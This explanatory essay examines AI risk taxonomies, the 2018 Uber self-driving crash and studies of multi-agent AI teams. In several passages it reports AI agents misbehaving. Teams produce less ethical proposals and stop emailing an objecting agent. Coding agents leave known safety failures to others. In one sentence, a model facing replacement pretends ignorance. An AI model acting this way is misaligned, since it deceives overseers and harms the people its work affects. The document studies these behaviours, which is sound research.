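The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

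Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent a crash, not if it could only reduce the impact. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

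The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The agency calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

The agency then listed contributing factors, three of which concerned Uber. The company had assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly, and done too little about "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. The agency traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. It had installed cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

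The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car with an operator inside. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, investigators learned that state bodies had collected no information from the companies to monitor their safety.

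The NTSB's six recommendations differ in emphasis from its probable cause, since all of them concern how organisations manage or regulate testing. Two went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported that the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint about the last causal step, except that the agency still called the last link the probable cause.

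Marc Green criticised that choice in *Death By Uber 4*. He agreed with the NTSB that a driver will inevitably lose vigilance after dozens of routine trips around the same route, so he found it inexplicable that the agency named the operator as the cause and the company and the state only as contributors. Rosenau's question about Kennedy and Nixon helps here. If almost anyone in the operator's seat would have stopped watching, the cause lies mainly in the job. The evidence is mixed. Research on automation finds that people are very poor at monitoring machines for rare failures, but the operator also put on a television programme against company rules, which is different from letting attention drift.

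### The shorter account of 2019

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article nine months before the final report. They wrote that the car detected the victim in time but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake under commercial and career pressure. They did not mention the operator, the pedestrian's behaviour or the state of Arizona.

The NTSB's final report differs from this account. The software detected something 5.6 seconds before impact but predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before, when avoiding one would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Two braking systems were involved, and the NTSB says they were restricted because of false alarms, radar interference and conflicting commands. The report does not mention Uber's competitors or its new chief executive, the sources of pressure in the 2019 article. According to Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, a 2018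 NTSB report had already cited Uber's explanation that it disabled emergency braking to reduce the potential for erratic driving.

The technical and commercial reasons may both be true, since a car that brakes for imaginary obstacles would also look bad beside a rival's. But the final report supports only the technical ones. It therefore strengthens Zwetsloot and Dafoe's general point that a long chain of causes led to the crash, but not their more specific claim that market pressure was one of them. Their explanation also leaves out the person whose job was to stop the car, going straight from the car's vision system back to the engineers.

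### One crash and the risk of another

By DeepMind's counterfactual test, the crash was not structural, because several single changes would probably have prevented it:

| Single change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The operator watches the road. | The NTSB concluded that she would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. |
| The Volvo's own emergency brakes stay on. | In Volvo's simulations, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. |
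| The car uses Uber's software from six months later. | In Uber's simulation, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her. |

The two companies ran these simulations on their own products, and Volvo's assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. A test by a British research centre also supports the second row. The centre restaged the crash with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the collision or slowed down considerably.

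In DeepMind's terms, the software made a mistake, because it caused harm without recognizing that a person was there. Nobody intended the harm, so it was not misuse.

The answer is different for the risk of such crashes than for this particular crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Since Uber seldom checked, other operators had probably broken the rule too. Replacing any one of these operators would have made little difference to the risk.

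Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 250 operators, one per car, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal crash in a year. The company can expect 250 × 0.001 = 0.25 fatal crashes a year. If one operator becomes perfectly attentive, the figure falls only to 0.249. If adding a second person to every car halves the risk, it falls to 0.125. A historian studying one crash could still correctly say that an attentive operator would have prevented it.

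The two versions of the structural test have different units of analysis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask about the level of risk, whereas DeepMind asks whether a harm "would not have been prevented". The result also depends on who counts as one agent. No single operator could do much about the risk from Uber's fleet, but Uber could. After the crash, it put two people in each car again and kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on. Uber could not make these changes to its competitors' cars, and the NTSB noted in November 2019 that other companies were still free to test in Arizona as Uber had.

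### A perspective or a list

Clarke prefers to treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, which is one answer to such difficulties. In practice, this means looking for incentives that make people, even competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to do something harmful. If researchers publish a powerful language model to build their reputations and someone uses it for mass disinformation, the harm is a misuse with a structural cause.

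Clarke concluded that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) is structural. Better questions are how important structural causes are for a given risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. Someone could still reserve the term "structural risk" for risks in which structural causes matter most, but its boundaries would be vague.

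The crash also gives a reason, which Clarke did not mention, not to divide causation into proportions. If either an attentive operator or working automatic brakes on the Volvo would have prevented Herzberg's death, both failures were necessary for it. An analyst could then attribute 100 per cent of the death to the operator and 100 per cent to the brakes, for a total of 200 per cent.

Other writers continued to use "structural risks" as the name for a group of risks. *What we're missing the case for structural risks from AI*, a forum post, defines them as risks in which bad outcomes arise from an accumulation of events, and suggests that they might turn out to be the most important. Comparing their importance with that of other risks requires telling structural risks apart from the others, and Clarke doubted that this could be done.

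Clarke used the Uber crash as an example of a risk with structural causes, adding that it "could also be well-described" as an accident. The example wrongly described the victim as a passenger. A commenter objected that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. Clarke replied that the post had never called the crash simply an accident, but conceded that the wording was too strong. By then, Clarke also thought that the discussion of perspectives and categories mostly added needless abstraction. The main point was that harm can come from bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often comes from all three. One could call a harm an accident if it came "mostly" from incompetence and structural if it came "mostly" from incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean.

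### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argued for dropping the division between accident and misuse. He thought that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and expected companies to release AI systems recklessly unless governments regulated them. In his view, calling the resulting disaster an accident would absolve people who should have known better, and calling it misuse would suggest that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. He thought the more realistic culprit was a somewhat selfish person who accepts a small risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

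Several readers denied that "accident" excuses anyone. John Wentworth associated the word with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's paper, thought the word tends to invite blame when a company has released a product. People speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, and hold Boeing responsible for them. The word "structural", by contrast, suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

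Krueger called this a good point, but worried that without the structural framing people would think developers just needed to be more careful, and would overlook their incentives to be less careful. Shah's concern resembles Krasner's about bureaucratic politics, that an explanation that spreads responsibility widely can let leaders escape blame. Shah's concern is a reason to choose words carefully, but it does not settle whether incentives caused the harm.

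The NTSB's report shows that usage varies even among specialists. The report is labelled an "Accident Report" on its cover, but the agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in an attached statement that the crash "was not an accident", because it was predictable and avoidable. Uber's training covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, which supports his claim that the crash was predictable. In the discussion of Krueger's post, Olivier Coutu reported that people in road safety were abandoning the word for similar reasons. But Erich Grunewald said that in aviation, engineers call every crash an accident and still take the risk very seriously.

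Steven Byrnes defended the distinction on other grounds. He argued that newcomers often assume someone must have wanted an AI catastrophe, so researchers need a way to describe one that the people who switched the system on did not want. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Rob Bensinger thought the real problem with the word "accident" was that it sounds minor. He would also count it as an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of an AI system, since the dictator's aims would no longer affect the outcome.

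Much of this disagreement is about connotations, and writers can avoid it by saying "unintended" when that is all they mean. Krueger objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities, and Byrnes agreed on this point. Byrnes imagined a war in which each country's AI system does what its generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire. No system behaves in unintended ways, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse.

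A comment under Clarke's post suggested borrowing a finer scale from the law:

- intent
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect
- recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of harm
- negligence, where the person should have known
- accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know

Krueger's selfish developer would be reckless on this scale, and would no longer have to be classed as either unlucky or malicious. But the scale applies to only one actor at a time. The operator in Tempe, Uber's managers and Arizona's officials might each deserve a different grade. The NTSB does not assign fault, so it did not grade any of them.

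## How published AI risk taxonomies mix actors, causes and outcomes

Most published AI risk taxonomies use more than one criterion to define their categories. A category can name an actor (who or what does the harm), an intention, a cause, a scale or the harm. A fire brigade would mix all five if it sorted house fires into "children", "arson", "faulty wiring", "large fires" and "smoke damage". A child playing with a broken socket could start a large fire that filled the house with smoke, and that fire would belong in every group except arson.

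### Where to put a race between developers

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a widely cited paper by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, has four categories:

- malicious use
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them
- organisational risks, such as accidents at companies with a weak safety culture
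- rogue AIs, which people can no longer control

Hendrycks and colleagues presented all four categories as causes, but some are further removed from the harm than others. A race might lead a company to neglect safety, and the neglect might lead it to release a system that escapes control. That catastrophe would belong in three of the four categories, because each of the three describes a different stage of what happened.

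Later writers mostly kept misuse and uncontrolled AI as categories, but they disagreed about how to classify the race between developers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists it as one of five "risk amplifiers", which make other risks more likely or more severe. This seems closer to how a race works, since competition does little harm until a developer does something dangerous. The paper also grades severity separately from cause, so "catastrophic" (affecting about a tenth of humanity) and "misuse" are in separate lists. It is less clear why the paper counts accidents as amplifiers too, since an accident is usually the harmful event itself, not something that makes other harm more likely.

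The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Over 100 experts helped to prepare it, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It has no category for the AI race, but it lists the pressure to put speed before safety among the reasons why AI risks are hard to manage.

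Two other papers treat the race as a risk in its own right. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) draws on a review of 86 academic documents to list 13 kinds of systemic risk and 50 sources of it. "Arms races" are part of the security risk on the first list, and "dangerous development races" are a source on the second. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) places "competitive dynamics" next to inequality and environmental harm in a list meant to classify risks by their effects, but describes it as competition that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, which is a cause.

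### The criteria category by category

The criteria in this table are an interpretation of each scheme's own definitions, and some categories need two.

| Scheme | Category | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Intention: people mean to do harm |
| | AI race | Cause: competition |
| | Organisational risks | Actor and cause: organisations with poor safety practices |
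| | Rogue AIs | Actor: an AI system outside human control |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Intention: people mean to do harm |
| | Malfunctions | Actor: an AI system that fails or behaves unexpectedly |
| | Systemic risks | Scale: deployment across society and the economy |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Misuse | Intention: people mean to do harm |
| | Misalignment | Actor: an AI system with the wrong goals |
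| | Systemic risks | Cause: AI's interaction with complex social systems |
| | Risk amplifiers | Cause: conditions that worsen other risks |
| Uuk and colleagues | All 13 kinds | Scale: harm to whole societies or economies |
| | Democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, harms to non-humans, information, power | Harm |
| | Irreversible change | Harm, and how long it lasts |
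| | Control | Actor: AI systems that act against human interests |
| | Governance | Cause: AI is complex and changes quickly |
| | Security | Harm and cause: instability, but also arms races |
| | Warfare | Cause: AI makes weapons more effective or more prone to failure |
| Kilian | Labels such as "state/trust" | Cause, at a named level |
| Slattery and colleagues | Discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation | Harm |
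| | Malicious actors and misuse | Actor and intention |
| | Human-computer interaction | Cause: how people rely on AI systems |
| | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Harm, although the group includes competition and weak governance |
| | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Actor: the AI system, its goals and its defects |

Misuse is the most consistent category, since every taxonomy that includes it defines it by someone's intention. The criteria for the other categories vary between taxonomies and often within a single one.

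Only Kilian's taxonomy consistently names levels of analysis. Its labels give the level, but they have the same form for a cause, such as distrust between states, as for an outcome, such as a global conflict, so a reader has to look at the whole chain of events to tell causes from outcomes.

### Systemic causes and systemic harm

The word "systemic" adds to the confusion because it can describe either where a risk comes from or how much damage it does. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from widespread deployment of AI across society, and note that the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm. Uuk and colleagues adopt the Act's definition, and point out that in finance the term usually means the risk that connected failures will bring down a whole financial system. Carina Prunkl worked on both documents, so the difference probably comes more from the documents'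 purposes than from ignorance of the other usage. Uuk and colleagues wanted to help policymakers apply the Act.

Suppose a lone terrorist uses AI to design a virus that kills millions of people. Under the Act, this could count as a systemic risk because the harm is enormous, and the Act's examples include deliberate misuse and biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues would call it malicious use, but they would classify a gradual loss of jobs as systemic even if no one had misused AI and no system had malfunctioned. The evidence they review shows no effect on total employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

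The size of a harm does not indicate the level of its cause. One person could do worldwide damage, while competition between two taxi companies might lead to the death of a single pedestrian. A reader who assumes that a risk that is "systemic" in the Act's sense must be caused by the whole system has confused the outcome with its cause.

The 50 sources that Uuk and colleagues list come from every level. Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, affects individual users. Conflicting design objectives arise among a system's designers and operators, surveillance by totalitarian regimes involves states, and geopolitical competition involves the international system. The list is alphabetical, so it does not group sources by level. The lists of 13 risks and 50 sources do not form a causal model either, because only hints in the descriptions indicate which of the 650 possible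 links between them exist.

Some of the listed sources are hard to tell apart from the listed risks. One source is AI development that moves faster than regulation, and the "governance" risk is that AI's complexity and rapid change will lead to failures of regulation. Similarly, misaligned objectives are a source, and the description of the control risk includes misalignment. Uuk and colleagues based this first version on a rapid review and planned to refine it. They recorded what academics had written without judging whether each risk was plausible, so some of the mixing may come from the literature.

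### Counting causes in 74 taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues offer the broadest evidence about how researchers classify AI risks. Their searches found 17,288 records. They used software to rank likely matches first, screened 7,945 records, read 91 in full and kept 43. Later recommendations from experts added 31, for a total of 74 documents. They extracted 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping the original wording where possible.

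Some taxonomies described how risks arise and others described the resulting harms. The researchers could not fit both into one scheme, so they built two. The domain taxonomy has seven groups of hazards and harms, listed in the table above. The causal taxonomy records which "entity" caused a risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after people started using the system.

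The coders began with a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy that sorted dangers by "cause". They found that word too broad because it seemed to include intention and timing as well, so they replaced it with "actor". An expert then objected that "actor" confused agents with tools, since guns kill people but are not actors, and the coders settled on "entity".

In the final version, a coder could choose "human", "AI" or "other". An earlier draft had an "environmental" label for risks without an actor. That label might have suited some structural causes, but the team later reduced each question to three answers.

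They were able to code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks by cause. Of these, they attributed 42 per cent to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans, and put 21 per cent under "other" (the figures are rounded). "Other" includes both risks that arise between people and AI systems and risks whose cause was unclear in the original source, so the 21 per cent is not an estimate of how many risks are structural.

The category "Human" is just as broad in another way, since it covers a fraudster, a careless company and a group of governments in an arms race. Classifying risks by the entity that caused them separates people from machines, but not individuals from organisations, states or the relations among states. A taxonomy can therefore classify actors clearly and still leave out levels of analysis entirely.

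This matters when someone uses the labels to choose a remedy. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the risks attributed to humans through training requirements and those attributed to AI through technical standards. But most entries about competition are in the human group, and training would do little to change the behavior of a developer who already knows the race is dangerous but fears losing it.

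### Misuse, competition and multi-agent risks

The supplementary tables show how consistently the coders classified different kinds of risk. Slattery and colleagues divide misuse into three kinds, which the first three rows of this table cover. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact with one another. The figures are percentages of the entries in each row:

| Kind of risk | Human | AI | Other entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
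|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 72 | 11 | 17 | 89 | – | 11 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 76 | 14 | 10 | 85 | 3 | 13 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 81 | 6 | 13 | 82 | 1 | 17 |
| Competitive dynamics | 65 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| Multi-agent risks | 6 | 66 | 28 | 28 | 43 | 28 |

One way to measure consistency is to ask how often two entries picked at random from the same row would have the same pair of labels, such as "human" and "intentional". There are nine possible pairs. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are their shares, the chance of a match is

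*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₉²

For competitive dynamics, the sum of the squared published shares is 0.38² + 0.14² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.19² + 0.10², or about 23 per cent. The sum is about 21 per cent for multi-agent risks and between roughly 50 and 60 per cent for the three kinds of misuse. It would be 11 per cent if all nine pairs were equally common.

Misuse is labelled consistently partly because a risk must, by definition, involve somebody's harmful purpose to count as misuse. The labels for competition may be split because entries describe different parts of the same process. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A company that skips a month of testing to beat a rival expects to launch sooner. If every rival does the same, all their products become less safe and none gains a lead, which was nobody's goal. One entry might describe the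 company's decision and another the result for the whole industry, so coders could correctly give them different labels.

That explanation is an inference, and other explanations are possible. Judging by the percentages, competition between developers has only about 20 entries, so a few unusual ones would change the split noticeably. The multi-agent entries come from five documents, or 7 per cent of the taxonomies. A single coder classified each risk, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would assign the same labels. The entries on concentration of power are also split almost evenly, with 35 per cent labelled intentional, 33 per cent unintentional and 31 per cent other.

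Misalignment raises a different problem with classifying risks by intention. About half of the entries on AI systems that pursue their own goals have the labels "AI" and "intentional". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* classifies similar behaviour as an accident because the designers did not intend it. Both labels are reasonable, but the first refers to the system's goals and the second to its designers' goals, so a category based on intention needs to specify whose intention matters.

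### Risks, mechanisms and causes

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) argues that most taxonomies confuse risks with the mechanisms through which they appear and with their underlying causes. In its example, a catalogue lists "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side, though the paper regards the first as a mechanism, the second as a harm and the third as a root cause. An auditor needs to distinguish them because the harm determines what to measure, the mechanism determines where to look, and the cause determines what to recommend.

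Their own audit method shows why the separation can be useful. An AI system might leak a person's email address because a user typed it in earlier, or because the system memorised it during training. The harm is similar, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues judge memorisation more strictly because users don't know it is happening. They give their worst severity score to memorisation rates of 30 per cent or more, but to leaks of information users typed in only at 60 per cent or more.

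The criticism fits several entries in the table, such as the inclusion of competition among socioeconomic harms. But the passage that makes it includes only an illustration, not a count of the taxonomies with this fault. The paper also comes from Eticas, a company that sells AI audits and has a commercial interest in the argument. Eticas publishes much of its list of risks but keeps most of its testing method private, and claiming that other taxonomies are of little use to auditors helps it sell that method.

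Their distinction between mechanisms and causes is also unclear. They call "dataset bias" a mechanism but give "unrepresentative training data" as an example of a cause, although the two are nearly the same thing. Whether something is a mechanism or a cause often depends on where an explanation starts. Biased data explains why a hiring system rejects qualified women, but someone could also ask why the company collected that data. Their top-level categories cover different kinds of things too. "Privacy and Confidentiality" concerns a harm, "Agentic AI" is a type of system, and "Organisational Readiness" describes the organisation that uses it.

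### Overlap, vague wording and mixed levels

Many of these faults are unrelated to levels of analysis. Some are ordinary overlap, where one event has two features that a taxonomy lists separately. Bengio and colleagues warn that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and Google DeepMind's researchers give a similar warning about their four areas. Bengio and colleagues discuss manipulation under malicious use, for example, and one of their illustrations is a fraudulent email written by an AI system. In another, researchers told a model to defend its goal at all costs and then suggested that they would replace it, and the model pretended not to know what had happened. The same section covers companion apps that make users dependent without anyone planning it, and the gradual loss of public trust in information.

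Manipulation is thus relevant to all three of their categories, but this overlap causes few problems unless someone adds the categories up. Slattery and colleagues had to sort more strictly because they were counting entries. AI-generated disinformation could belong under either misinformation or misuse, so they put each such entry in whichever group seemed most relevant. Other researchers design their taxonomies to avoid this choice, as Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell did with their decision tree.

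Other faults come from vague wording. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can mean that a model does not leak its training data or that a government does not spy on its citizens. "Systemic" is ambiguous in the same way. Defining such words in the taxonomy can fix the problem.

A list that mixes criteria is untidy, but it does not necessarily mix levels of analysis either. "Malicious use" refers to an intention and "discrimination" to a harm, yet both could describe what a single employer does with a hiring system.

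A list mixes levels in a stronger sense when it presents two risks as separate although one, at a larger or smaller scale, helps to produce the other, and the list does not explain how. Hendrycks and colleagues' categories of an AI race and rogue AIs are an example if they are read as separate dangers. So are the entries for unreliable AI systems and for competition between developers in Slattery and colleagues' domain taxonomy. Unreliability concerns a particular system and competition concerns relations among companies or states, but the taxonomy's definition of competition already mentions the release of "unsafe and error-prone systems".

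We could deal with overlap by giving an event two labels and with vagueness by writing a better definition, but neither would let us estimate how many more unreliable systems to expect if a third company joined a race between two.

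## Whether safe AI systems make a safe group

Researchers can put copies of one AI system into a simulated workplace or market and change only the group, whereas nobody can rerun a race between AI companies with a third competitor added. If the copies behave safely alone but not together, inferring the group's safety from that of each copy would be a fallacy of composition. Most of these experiments use AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks themselves, for example by running code or sending messages.

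Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of pursuing it. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In collusion, agents cooperate where outsiders want them to compete, for example as sellers in a market. A group can also have abilities that its members lack. For instance, someone could split a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps and give each to a different model.

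In one experiment, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Each model had learned a rule that works well among drivers who share it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

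In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on twelve tasks. In ten of them, the agents wrote consulting proposals for clients whose aims invited misconduct, such as a bank that wanted bigger profits from its loans. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals served the client better but were less ethical. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave single agents' proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and teams' proposals 0.38. Single agents refused more often, but refusals accounted for only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap measured by an automated grader. When an agent in a team raised an ethical objection, the others sometimes stopped sending it emails.

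Several of the same researchers then looked for the cause. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals. In a second task, they built a program that recommends news articles, and most of the popular articles were false.

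Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. This table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored:

| Claude model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
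| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. A team's good result on one task is therefore poor evidence of how it will do on another. Hammond and colleagues had expected agents with a shared goal to coordinate better as they became more capable, but the sepsis results do not fit this.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Each coder wrote one part of the program, and often no agent ran the finished version on real records. Agents that saw the program miss patients sometimes ignored the problem or left it to another agent. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting statistically for whether any agent had tested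 the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points. The researchers did not control these behaviours, so the adjustment does not prove that these behaviours caused the gap. In the news task, the adjustment reduced the difference only from 12 points to 10.

Several obvious remedies did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's code and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team. With both measures in place, Mythos Preview's teams caught more sepsis cases than the single agent did. However, a high safety score does not by itself show good judgement, since a program that treated everyone would catch every case at four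 times the permitted cost.

### When a safer model makes a safer team

Better training of the individual model sometimes closes most of the gap between single agents and teams. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' ethical disadvantage shrank from 0.48 to less than 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to less than 0.01 in a sepsis task. Single agents scored about the same as before in both tasks, so the new model had improved mainly in how it behaved in a team. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so teams still scored 0.14 lower.

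Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, but this offers limited reassurance. Single agents running on GPT-4.1 already had low ethics scores, so the teams' scores had little room to fall. GPT-5-mini struggled with the mechanics of teamwork, such as putting emails in the right format.

A team of agents that performs well with one model may not perform well with the next. In one study, teams running on Opus 4.5 nearly matched the single agent on sepsis. In Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, teams running on Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell more than 30 points behind. The model may not be the only reason, because coders approved each other's work in the first study and had no direct contact in the second. A company that changed either the model or the team's organisation would therefore need to test the team again.

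### One agent for each user

Agents that serve different people can do badly together even if each is loyal to its own user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator for all users with teams that had a separate agent for each user. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30 per cent. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when they had a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value.

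Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. When each patient gave all the important facts in one call, teams running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 93 per cent of the time and the coordinator 97 per cent. When the facts arrived over several calls, the teams' success rate fell to 57 per cent, while the coordinator's was 93 per cent. The single agent's ability thus carried over to the team fairly well when each agent had all the facts about its own case, although Opus 5 teams trailed their coordinator by 12 percentage points even with complete information.

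In the clinic task, changing the individual agents largely solved the problem. The researchers told every agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent when they used a coordinator. Instructing every agent had failed in the sepsis task, perhaps because a clinic agent could complete its own patient's booking, whereas no coder was writing the whole program.

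Besides working alone, the coordinator had the advantage of seeing every user's request. Paliskara and colleagues also had assistants place group food orders and book trips. The agent that made the purchase often did so before reading a message about what another user wanted. When the researchers blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of previously failed Opus 5 attempts succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they simply ran them again. Most of these scenarios measure efficiency more than safety, but some of the group orders involved requests such as eating early because of medication, and teams did worse on those too.

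Sharing information does not help much if every agent reacts to it identically. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two resources, A and B. In all 24 trials with Anthropic's Haiku model, all nine chose A after seeing a record of a success there. They completed six jobs and left B idle, although a coordinated group could have completed eight. Any one agent would have done better by choosing B, but the agents could not see each other's choices. Copies of one model are more likely to all fail for the same reason than the Navy's separate Polaris teams were.

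### Conventions and majorities

A group can develop a preference that its members do not seem to have. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name. Each agent could see its last five rounds. The groups settled on a shared name, although the instructions did not mention a group. With two names to choose from, agents showed no significant preference in their first choice, but one name became the convention more often than the other.

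The bias came from how agents responded to experience. After one sequence of mismatches, an agent chose the name M 85 per cent of the time. After the same sequence with the two names swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. So the individual members were biased, but a test of their first choices could not detect it. Some apparent gaps between individuals and groups may similarly disappear once researchers test individuals in the situations that a group creates.

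A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), measured how four models responded to every possible record of past rounds, then used those responses to simulate groups of any size. Interaction could strengthen a preference, create one or reverse it. For example, given the words "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o groups showed only mild effects. Above a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, chance no longer affected which word won, and equations based on the individual responses could predict the winner. Such a prediction is a translation between levels in Singer's sense, but it required far more information about individuals than their initial preferences.

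De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found a simpler rule for groups that choose between two opinions, A and B. They showed an agent everyone else's opinion, asked for its own, and repeated this with one agent after another. For most of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions they tried, the probability that an agent chose A was close to

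½{1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}

Here *m* is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B, *β* is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and *h* is the agent's own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose that *β* is 2 and that everyone in a large group starts with opinion B. If all the agents reconsider at once in each round, the rule gives these percentages for A:

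| Round | Weak leaning towards A (*h* = 0.1) | Strong leaning towards A (*h* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 23 |
| 4 | 3 | 37 |
| 5 | 3 | 63 |
| 6 | 3 | 93 |

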